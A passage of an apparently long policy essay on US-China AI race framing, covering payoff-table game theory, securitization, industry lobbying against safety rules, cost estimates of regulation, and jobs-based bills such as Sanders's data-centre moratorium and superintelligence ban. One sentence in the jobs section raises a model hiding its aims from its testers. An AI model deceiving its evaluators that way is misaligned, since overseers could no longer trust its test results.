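In the first two columns of numbers, A gets less from racing alone than from peace because it might lose control of its system or provoke an attack. When both race, each has an even chance of winning, and rushing halves the value of whatever they get.

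If the loser can catch up, A does better by holding back, whatever B does, since 10 beats 8 and 4 beats 3. A critique of the race metaphor published by Lawfare, a site on law and national security, describes this kind of world, in which AI competition has no finish line and rivals quickly copy what the leader learns. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* likewise treats the claim that AI could give a decisive strategic advantage as a premise that needs its own defence.

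If the winner takes all, A should still hold back when B does, because holding back is worth 10 and racing is worth 8. But if B races, A should race too, because racing is worth 2 and holding back is worth 0. A's best choice now depends on how likely it thinks B is to race. If it sees a 20 percent chance, holding back is worth 8 on average and racing is worth 6.8. At 60 percent, holding back is worth 4 and racing is worth 4.4. The two are equal at 50 percent.

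B is making the same calculation about A. If speeches and essays in both capitals push each side's estimate past 50 percent, both will race and each will end up with 2 instead of 10. Each can then point to the other's project as proof that it was right to worry. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, and credible evidence that the other side is holding back can solve it.

Reassurance doesn't help in the last column, because A does better by racing whatever B does: it gets 12 rather than 10 if B holds back, and 3 rather than 0 if B races. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A government ends up in this position if it values permanent dominance above peace, or if it decides that it is unlikely to lose control of its own system.

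### Is it a trust dilemma?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the racers' own assumptions to argue that superintelligence is a trust dilemma. If superintelligence could overpower any army, it could also overpower a developer that lost control of it. A rival that saw it coming would have reason to attack early. At home, the few people in charge of the system could stage a coup, which would defeat the purpose of an American project meant to protect democracy.

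They also ask how a country could race without provoking an attack. The rival might not realise what was at stake, but then there would be nobody to race against. The project might stay secret, although satellites can detect the data centres it would need. Or the rival might think it could win, in which case the leader would have no time to spare for safety. Espionage makes this worse for the leader, because the lead disappears if spies can steal the work, and the rival has more reason to use force if they can't.

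Katzke and Futerman give each country a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. On these numbers, a country should hold back unless it thinks the other is more than about 89 percent likely to race. They conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough. These numbers are invented, like the ones above, but in general, the worse racing looks, the less a country needs to trust the other before holding back.

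They admit that a government can rationally race even when it knows the danger. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, and it regards Chinese dominance and a Chinese loss of control as equally disastrous, so building looks safer. This is their reply to Sears, who thought that states devoted to their own survival were inconsistent in tolerating threats to everyone. The example also shows that changing one estimate can reverse the decision. If a trusted adviser persuaded the president that China's chance was really 5 percent, the same reasoning would favor stopping.

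*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* reaches the opposite conclusion because the prize is so large. It describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first, so each would launch an unfinished system to stop its rival from launching one. Teaching officials about loss of control would not be enough to stop them in that situation.

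Rendall and his co-authors share many of Katzke and Futerman's worries but are less sure that a race would lead to an early attack. Many policymakers dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country striking a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. They think that could change if one side's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

The weakest part of *The Manhattan Trap* is probably its argument about verification. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a country is complying, but a country won't let them see enough to threaten its security. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is so rare. Katzke and Futerman, who draw on their work, think a treaty on superintelligence would avoid this problem because the largest training projects would look different from civilian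 ones. That is doubtful, since the companies most likely to build superintelligence train their strongest models for sale. Katzke and Futerman also concede in a footnote that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make a treaty harder to police.

This theory does not show that essays and speeches change a government's estimate of its rival. American companies and officials have talked about an AI race with China since 2017, yet Rendall and colleagues still see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They note that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government convinced that the winner takes all would be unlikely to do. If talk of a race is a self-fulfilling prophecy, it has so far come true slowly, if at all, though the critics could fairly answer that they would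 rather not wait for better evidence.

### Who is in charge after the agencies arrive

Leicht worries about a different self-fulfilling prophecy inside Washington. Companies and think tanks predict that the security state will take over AI. Others then rewrite their proposals in security language to fit the regime they expect, which makes the prediction look more credible. He jokes about the rush to rename the safety institute. Soon people are debating how to securitize AI well instead of whether to do it at all.

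He thinks there is still a choice, because technologies vary widely in how military they become. Aircraft carriers and the Manhattan Project are at one extreme, and energy production is somewhere in the middle. Computers and the internet have stayed mostly civilian despite their strategic importance.

He argues for staying near the civilian end partly because secrecy would limit who can take part in the debate. Once the most capable systems are secret, an official can tell an outside expert that she doesn't know what they can do. The government can move decisions about risk out of public view by declaring them matters of national security. Even joining the debate may require a clearance. Safety advocates have influence mostly through published research, open hearings and the press, and they would give up much of it to people who have no obligation to share their priorities.

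Leicht also expects military competition to encourage more corner-cutting than commercial competition does. And he thinks the change would be irreversible, because the government would have classified the information and the Pentagon would resist giving up its new budget line.

"Irreversible" is too strong a word, because the internet, one of his examples of a civilian technology, grew out of a network the Pentagon paid for. But that network was never the subject of a public campaign about national survival, and it took decades to become today's internet. Safety advocates who expect superintelligence soon can't count on having that long.

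There is better evidence that once a frame wins public acceptance, others can use it for purposes its promoters did not intend. Transformer describes how the Biden administration used the race with China to justify restricting chip sales, and how the Trump administration kept the race argument but reversed much of the policy. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said a new model from DeepSeek showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's AI order. The agencies had little to do with either episode. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns more generally that policymakers who equate AI leadership with national security create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation".

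Leicht calls securitization "a very reasonable position" and objects mainly to people treating it as settled. He thinks free-market technology investors, Republicans who want fewer foreign conflicts and parts of the safety movement could form a coalition against it.

Another critic of Aschenbrenner, writing in early 2025, thought it was probably too late to keep AI out of national security. The critic proposed that governments treat only particular activities as security threats, such as releasing dangerous models for anyone to download, speeding up development abruptly, or building AI into weapons. On this view, Washington drew the wrong lesson from DeepSeek by worrying that the company was Chinese, when it could have tried to establish a norm against openly releasing models above a certain capability. The narrower approach would give security agencies a defined job, but a government that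 adopts it could later expand the list of threats.

### Would the rivalry exist anyway?

Defenders of the security framing have a strong reply to these arguments. The United States and China were rivals before anyone in AI safety wrote about the rivalry, and each government would notice the other's data centres without being prompted. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Both countries' armed forces want the technology, and the most likely place for them to fight is Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

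The AI race also has richer promoters than the safety movement does. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". Trump has since written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If every safety advocate stopped using security language, officials would still hear it from contractors, investors and the president, but they would hear less about loss of control.

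This reply is convincing about the rivalry, but less so about the idea that one country will soon win everything. In the payoff table, the loser of an ordinary rivalry may be able to catch up. Governments had to learn from someone that AI might be different, and some of the people who told them were worried about catastrophe. Transformer cites WIRED reporting that traces the 2022 chip controls to a small group of officials. One of them was Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford.

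To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know what Beijing responds to. If rivalry alone drives Chinese decisions, China's spending, secrecy and state control over computing power should follow American models, budgets and chip rules, and a change of tone in Washington should make no difference. If the critics are right, some Chinese decisions should follow American statements that came with no new policy, and officials in Beijing should cite those statements when they argue for a crash programme. Public documents would be weak evidence, because a government that already wants to race will readily blame its rival. Records of internal arguments would be much better evidence, but outsiders are least likely to see them.

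Speeches usually coincide with new measures, so their effects are hard to separate. Mark Beall wanted Trump and Xi to sign a sentence about shared risk. Their signing it would be a fairly clean test, provided export controls stayed exactly as they were. If a working channel then opened and neither side sped up, that would suggest words matter. If nothing changed, that would support the people who think hardware drives the rivalry.

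Leicht's worry is easier to check. A few years after a security agency takes on a measure that safety advocates asked for, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, someone could find out whether the tests still cover loss of control, whether outside scientists can see the results, and whether anyone has ever delayed a model because of them.

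## The argument that safety rules would hand the lead to China

Safety advocates raised the subject of China in Washington to get the government to act on AI. Many investors, executives and officials accept much of what Aschenbrenner and Amodei say about the danger of Chinese AI, but they cite it as a reason for the United States to impose as few rules as possible on AI developers.

### The case for light rules

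In an essay against AI safety regulation, which Transformer quotes, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen writes that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". On this view, American courts, voters and customers can respond if an American company releases a dangerous product, but they would have no power over a Chinese government that dominated the technology. A rule that makes American AI a little safer therefore does more harm than good if it also makes Chinese dominance a little more likely.

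The bargain looks worse still if a country that falls behind can never catch up. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, making this argument. The United States could have answered a Soviet lead in missiles by speeding up production, but better AI helps to build better AI, so the leader also improves faster and the follower may never close the gap. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, now thinks AI that fully improves itself is likely to become possible in 2027, a year earlier than he used to expect.

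The lead may also be short. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, put it at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defence think tank, argues that the law would force American companies to follow safety rules, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. China is behind in the most advanced models and in hardware, so it gains from anything that slows everyone else.

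Sacks defines victory differently from Brose. He told reporters and audiences that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". This is a contest over diffusion, the spread and everyday use of a technology. A country wins it by selling chips, software and standards abroad, and nobody has to build superintelligence. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea that AI will soon match people across most intellectual work "effectively proven wrong".

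Opponents of regulation often use both versions of the argument, although the two are hard to reconcile. If Brose is right, a short delay could mean permanent defeat, but AI that designs its own successors is also what safety researchers most fear losing control of. If Krishnan is right, it is too early to fear either permanent defeat or that loss of control.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has stated the trade-off between safety and speed more openly than most officials. When he ordered the armed forces to put AI into a range of military systems, he said that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose aims do not quite match its makers'. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes him alongside Vice President JD Vance, who worries that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." It also quotes Chuck Schumer,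 the Democratic leader in the Senate, who warned that a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind everywhere.

### The Action Plan of July 2025

The White House made this argument official on 23 July 2025 in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance, which it compares to the race to the Moon. Its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*).

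The first part of the plan is mostly about removing rules. The White House told federal agencies to find and repeal regulations that could hinder AI, including environmental ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan*. Andrews's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* describes the plan as another attempt to stop states from passing their own AI laws. The plan used funding to do this, telling agencies that hand out money for AI to consider how heavily a state regulates it.

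Sacks's idea of victory shaped the plan's foreign policy section. Phenomenal World (2025) describes a change of priority from keeping advanced chips from rivals to exporting American chips, data storage and models worldwide. Sacks's podcast, *All-In*, co-hosted the launch event, where Trump signed executive orders putting some of the plan into effect.

The plan still supported some safety work. It asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, to examine frontier models for national-security risks, and it called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems. So the race argument was compatible with the government studying dangerous models, as long as it didn't delay them.

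### From facial recognition to the midterms

The argument is older than the current worry about AI catastrophe. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused the data of millions of Facebook users. He told senators that if they restricted American work on technologies such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier he had been trying to win over the Chinese government.

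By 2023, companies and national-security figures were also citing the race with China to oppose antitrust and privacy rules, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analysed the Senate's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 and identified "AI nationalism", the belief that American AI companies carry the country's values, as one of the assumptions that witnesses and senators shared. One chief executive warned senators against adopting regulations like China's, implying that regulation is wrong partly because China does it.

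The first big fight over catastrophic risk came in California in 2024. The state bill SB 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

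The veto is weak evidence for the power of the race argument. Newsom said he objected to the bill because it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign-policy magazine, noted at the time that opponents had also made many ordinary economic arguments. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety practices. Andreessen's account is more direct evidence. He said that policymakers in Washington often favour regulation until he mentions China, and then start talking about needing to beat it. He has an interest in believing this, but he was describing his own conversations.

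In 2025 the industry tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. On 22 May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause barring them from doing so for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, the clause's main advocate in the Senate, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style rules. The head of one industry group called the moratorium important in the race against China, and a similar claim appeared in advertisements. The American Edge Project, a campaign group funded by Meta, also ran advertisements about the race, and its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead.

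The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the clause, and Cruz voted with the majority. Republican senators and governors had objected that it would stop states from protecting children and artists from AI, and they kept objecting despite the argument about China. Three weeks later, the Action Plan set out other measures with the same aim.

The industry then turned to elections. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). It raised more than $100 million to support friendly candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two super PACs of its own.

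By mid-October 2026 Leading the Future had spent only $28.4 million. Hashim and Irwin report that it spent $8.2 million of that opposing Alex Bores in a New York congressional race. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The group also spent $200,000 supporting a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million after OpenAI staff objected.

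The side making this argument did badly in the November elections. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that candidates backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by the next morning. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans the AI groups supported lost. But White's totals combine AI and cryptocurrency money, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes much of the anger at AI to data centres. Democrats also won control of Congress, so some of these Republicans would probably have lost regardless of voters' views on AI.

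The argument has done much better with the president. In May 2026 he called off the signing of an order on model testing because he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead (Sheehan 2026, *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*). He signed a lighter version two weeks later. Over eight years, the argument helped shape one national plan and delay one order, but it failed badly in the Senate and did not stop California from passing a disclosure law.

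### Who used the argument, and who gained

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how the technology industry has used the race with China to promote the policies it favours. One of the co-authors also wrote a companion article for Transformer, based largely on the paper, which follows the story from 2017 using testimony, advertisements, lobbying papers and other outlets' reporting. The main finding is that companies with very different interests made the same argument for different ends.

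| Who | What they used the argument for | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Palantir and Scale AI | More Pentagon spending on AI | Contracts worth up to $10 billion for Palantir and a $249 million deal for Scale |
| Andreessen Horowitz | The defeat of SB 1047 | A veto, for other stated reasons |
| OpenAI | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules | An Action Plan that backed construction and government use |
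| Nvidia | Freedom to sell chips abroad | Conditional permission to sell H200 chips to China |
| Anthropic | Tighter limits on chip sales to China | Strict controls under Biden, looser ones under Trump |

OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission to the White House before the Action Plan, and used it to support every proposal. Aschenbrenner gained as well. Soon after he published *Situational Awareness*, he started an investment fund that holds mainly energy, chip and data-centre companies and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

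A history of this kind can show who made the argument and who did well afterwards, but not whether policies would have been different without it. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but armed forces have many reasons to want AI. Nvidia and Anthropic also asked for opposite policies in the name of beating China, so an official who fully accepts the race argument still has to decide which of them is right.

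The critics have ties too, because one donor has funded both journalism that attacks the race argument and organisations that promoted it. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, which is edited by Hashim, who co-wrote the paper. It also supports the centre where the article's author works, as the article discloses. The foundation earlier gave $30 million to OpenAI, and it also funded RAND and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two of the institutions that the article credits with shaping Biden's policy of containing China. These ties don't make the history wrong.

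### What would the rules cost?

The case against safety rules holds only if they would slow developers enough to matter. In late 2025, Scott Alexander tried to estimate the slowdown in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He looked at SB 53, a similar New York bill and a federal proposal. These mostly required the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and check whether their models could help someone hack infrastructure or build biological weapons.

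Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already did similar checks, on budgets that he estimated at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same. He guessed that OpenAI would spend $25 billion to $75 billion on training the unreleased GPT-6, so testing would add at most 0.1 percent to the cost. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for outside audits and chips that report their location, which advocates were likely to seek next.

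Alexander put the American advantage in computing power at ten to one, which he estimated is worth one to two years. If training costs 2 percent more, the advantage falls to about 9.8 to one. Assuming each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, the lead shrinks by three to six days.

Alexander then supposed that there were ten rules, each costing ten times his estimate. If each added 10 percent, training would cost about 2.6 times as much. By the same conversion, that would mean a delay of five to ten months, roughly the whole lead that Sacks claims. So the race argument is weak against the bills Alexander examined, but it could become strong if many costlier rules accumulated.

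Alexander's estimate also does not account for lost time. The figure of a thousandth leaves out delay, and the 1 percent figure counts it only as an expense. If the American lead is six to nine months, a 30-day wait before release takes up between 11 and 17 percent of it, and a 90-day wait takes up between a third and a half. However, a company that is waiting to release a model can still use it internally and train the next one. It would mostly lose customers, which matters if winning means selling American technology to the world, but much less if it means being first to build AI that improves itself. His method also has no obvious way to put a number on a government's power to block a release, which Amodei has since proposed.

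Alexander, who belongs to the safety movement, concedes that some rules could do real harm. His example is a 2024 Colorado law that makes schools, hospitals and businesses assess every year whether the AI they use discriminates. Such a law burdens thousands of small organisations and could slow the everyday use of AI, where he thinks China has its best chance. He also points out that some safety rules would help the United States compete. Under SB 53, companies must say how they secure unreleased models, which should make it harder for Chinese spies to steal them.

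Alexander thinks chips matter far more than any of this. He cites projections that freely selling advanced chips to China would cut the American advantage in computing power from at least ten to one to about two to one. David Feith, in a paper from the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, also names computing power as the factor most likely to decide the contest. Sacks opposes safety rules and favours selling chips, a position Alexander finds hard to reconcile with fear of losing to China. The position makes more sense if Sacks mainly wants the world to depend on American suppliers.

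### China tested its models and narrowed the gap

China's experience is a partial test of whether rules make a country fall behind. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says Beijing began regulating AI seriously in 2021 and has since issued more than half a dozen binding national rules. Since 2023, companies have had to register and test generative AI models before releasing them to the public. To pass, a model must give the "correct" answer to at least 90 percent of the questions on sensitive political and social topics. Companies must also screen their training data.

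The rules did slow Chinese firms down at first. Some waited several months for permission to launch, and others gave up on generative AI and moved into industrial uses. When the rules took effect in mid-2023, China's best models were far behind America's and seemed likely to fall further back. By early 2025 DeepSeek was producing models good enough to wipe hundreds of billions of dollars off the value of American technology shares.

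Sheehan thinks capital, research talent and computing power matter much more than policy, and that these have since helped American companies regain some of their advantage. He doesn't claim that regulation helped China catch up, but he gives Chinese regulators some credit for writing narrow rules quickly and revising them as they learned, which made enforcement more reasonable.

China's record is only one case, and it might have caught up sooner without the rules. The rules also apply to public release, so a laboratory could keep training while it waited, and a country that is catching up can copy others in a way that a leader can't. Even so, the record is hard to reconcile with the idea that months of compulsory testing lose the race. It also undermines the National Institute for Public Policy's claim that the Communist Party would let its own companies ignore rules, at least where the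 party cares about the result. The party cares a great deal about censorship, but it might enforce a rule against losing control of AI less strictly.

The American record supports the same conclusion. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. An article from AEI, another conservative think tank, cites a more recent figure of 2.7 percent from Stanford researchers. Nobody can convert a gap in test scores directly into months, but the American lead shrank even though Washington imposed hardly any binding safety rules on AI developers over these years.

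Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race and asks whether dropping safety rules would help a country win it. He calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it depends on three assumptions, all of which he thinks are false: that the lead would last, that the rules slow innovation a good deal, and that the country would end up safer overall.

He has good evidence that leads have been short. Arbel and Tokson give the example of OpenAI's o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Brose would reply that self-improving AI will change this. Arbel and Tokson doubt it, because they expect chips, factories and electricity to limit progress. China is strong in at least factories and electricity.

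Abiri's case on innovation is weaker. He acknowledges that much of the research on how regulation affects innovation is about environmental rules. One review he cites found that these rules generally had small effects on competitiveness, but evidence from pollution standards applies only loosely to AI. His last point is the most important for safety advocates. If a country removes checks on models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, its enemies can use those models too, and a rushed system that its makers can't control endangers the country that built it.

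### Would the industry have said it anyway?

Companies evidently did not need safety advocates' help to use competition with China as an argument against regulation. Critics suspect that advocates who feared catastrophe gave the industry its best argument against regulation, because they also told Washington that it must stay ahead of China. But Zuckerberg used the argument to protect facial recognition in 2018, and companies later used it against antitrust and privacy rules. Safety advocates had little to do with those debates.

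The advocates did make the argument about China more alarming. Zuckerberg treated China as a commercial competitor. According to Transformer, three ideas became popular among Biden's officials after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got it first would dominate permanently. Researchers and think tanks concerned with catastrophic risk did a lot to spread these ideas. Brose's warning about a lead that nobody can recover is similar, and it is a much stronger argument against delay than the fear of losing customers.

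But Trump's advisers mostly rejected those ideas and wrote a plan to beat China anyway. They had allies and donors who wanted fewer rules, and they could have argued for the plan just as well on the grounds of exports and market share. The Action Plan would probably be much the same if no safety advocate had mentioned China, though opinion columns, and perhaps some votes in Congress, might be different.

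The clearest damage has been to advocates' own credibility. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group of internet-policy researchers, calls it incoherent for Anthropic to want global rules that would need China's cooperation while trying to deny China chips. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) makes a related complaint about a recent essay in which Amodei warns both that China might take the lead and that AI might escape human control. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI that powerful. Anthropic can answer that a large lead would allow time for caution. But this supports caution only if listeners accept the whole plan, and opponents of regulation can embrace the lead and ignore the rest.

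In 2018, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh warned other AI researchers about the dangers of describing AI development as a race. In September 2026, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google said they supported a coordinated slowdown. Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026) report in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* that Trump and Sacks responded within a day or so by defending light regulation. Trump said the country had to outpace China, an argument Amodei and Altman had been making to Washington for years.

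## The case for arguing from jobs and industrial strategy

Senators who were worried about children and artists rejected the ban on state AI laws despite warnings about China. The case for talking about jobs rests on a similar observation, that voters will back limits on a technology over a harm they expect to suffer themselves. A lost job is much easier to picture than an AI system its makers can't correct. Limits that win support because of jobs might also cover dangers that voters think about less. The industrial-strategy argument is that AI companies want land, electricity and contracts from the state, which could ask for safety measures in return.

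### Job loss as the way in

Amodei was already warning about entry-level office jobs in May 2025, when he told Axios that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. He named technology, finance, law and consulting as fields at risk, and said companies and officials should stop "sugar-coating" what was coming. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO predicts 20% unemployment from AI*, he also suggested taxing every response an AI model gives.

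A senator soon cited his numbers, or very similar ones. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, quotes Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, warning of 10 to 20 percent unemployment within five years. In November 2025 Hawley and Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill that would make large companies and federal agencies tell the Labor Department how AI was affecting their layoffs, hiring and retraining. Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025) described the bill as a sign of unease in both parties, even as the Trump administration promoted AI as the key to American competitiveness.

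The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Two Democrats and a Republican delegate introduced a House version in June 2026. It had still not become law in December.

Most of the other federal proposals are just as modest. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on the subject in the year to March 2026, and finds that they mainly aim to collect data and support training. Two later bills would spend more. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would make the companies that profit most from AI pay into a federal trust fund for workers (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden's bill would extend unemployment benefits from the current maximum of about 26 weeks to 52 weeks when the jobless rate reaches 8.5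 percent (Blake, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, 2026).

None of these bills addresses loss of control. The Labor Department could have perfect figures on layoffs and still not know whether a new model was hiding its aims from the people testing it. Anyone who talks about jobs to reduce that danger needs to connect the two, and Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, has made the clearest attempt.

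### From a jobs report to a ban on superintelligence

Sanders began with employment. In October 2025 his committee staff warned in the subtitle of a report that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade, more than half the country's total. He made his case in a Fox News opinion piece the same morning, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*. The forecast was flimsy. According to The Hill's *Almost 100M jobs could be lost to AI, automation*, his staff had asked ChatGPT to predict how automation would affect various occupations.

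The leaders of the AFL-CIO (the main American union federation), the United Auto Workers and the American Federation of Teachers joined Sanders at a press conference where he asked how anyone could "throw millions of people out on the street" without a plan (Shapero, *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*). Unions have members in every state and long experience of lobbying, which AI safety groups lack.

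In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the building of AI data centres. The Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, opens with a list of ten prominent people and what they have said or plan to do. It cites six of them, including Amodei and the head of Ford, for predictions or plans about replacing workers. It also lists the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 10 to 20 percent, and Mark Zuckerberg, whose planned site in Louisiana will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans.

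The bill would halt all construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed further laws. Those laws would have to do several things:

- make the federal government review and approve AI products before release, to ensure that they don't threaten workers' well-being, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the companies' wealth with the public;
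- ensure that new data centres don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, and get no subsidies;
- let nearby communities refuse a data centre, and require union jobs at the ones that go ahead.

The construction moratorium is the most direct attempt so far to use the jobs argument to secure a wider limit on AI. A senator who cared only about growth would have to vote for federal approval of AI models to restart construction. In the meantime, the moratorium would also restrict computing power, which developers need more of to train stronger systems.

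But existing data centres could keep running, so companies could still train models in them. Companies would need approval only before releasing a model, so they could use a dangerous one internally. A freeze on building also protects incumbents like Google and Microsoft, which already own huge amounts of computing power. Newcomers would have to rent it from them. The ban on upgrades would reduce this advantage as chips aged, but slowly.

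There are also so many conditions that Congress might never meet them all, and no law is likely to prevent job displacement altogether. The moratorium might then never end, which someone who fears superintelligence might welcome but a legislator who was promised a temporary one would not.

The sponsors' answer to the argument about China is that the bill would ban exports of AI hardware to any country without comparable laws. The United States has no such laws yet, and it is hard to think of a country that has all of them. The ban would therefore amount to a nearly worldwide embargo, but it would not stop China from making its own chips.

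The bill's sponsors may have begun to play down its wider purpose. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) includes "the future of humanity" in its list of what safeguards must protect. Three months later, the Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) has "long-term economic and social stability" in the same place. This is only a change in a press release, since Ocasio-Cortez still spoke of "existential harm" and LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a public record of the bill's progress, lists the House and Senate bills as the same. It should still worry anyone who relies on concern about jobs to win support for preventing extinction, because the less familiar danger is easier to cut.

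But Sanders himself, with Representative Greg Casar, introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would also pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations would carry prison sentences of up to 20 years. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill.

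On 2 December Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency, though only the president can formally declare one. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor*, reports that he planned to argue that the stakes went beyond the economy to human survival. The ban bill has not moved since it reached the Commerce Committee (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*).

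Sanders's example doesn't settle whether arguing about jobs makes it easier to raise existential risk. He built an audience among workers before bringing it a much larger demand, but he may simply have come to fear superintelligence as scientists and executives kept warning about it. By September he was arguing about loss of control directly, which an advocate could have done from the start. Better evidence would be unions that came to the subject over layoffs and went on to campaign for the superintelligence ban.

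| Federal bill | Main measure | Does it address loss of control? | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hawley and Warner, November 2025 | Reports on AI's effects on jobs | No | Not passed |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, March 2026 | No new data centres until Congress passes safeguards | Partly, through limits on computing power and approval before release | Not passed |
| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | Ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | Yes | No movement since September |
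| Kelly, September 2026 | Industry-funded trust fund for workers | No | Not passed |
| Wyden, October 2026 | Longer unemployment benefits | No | Not passed |

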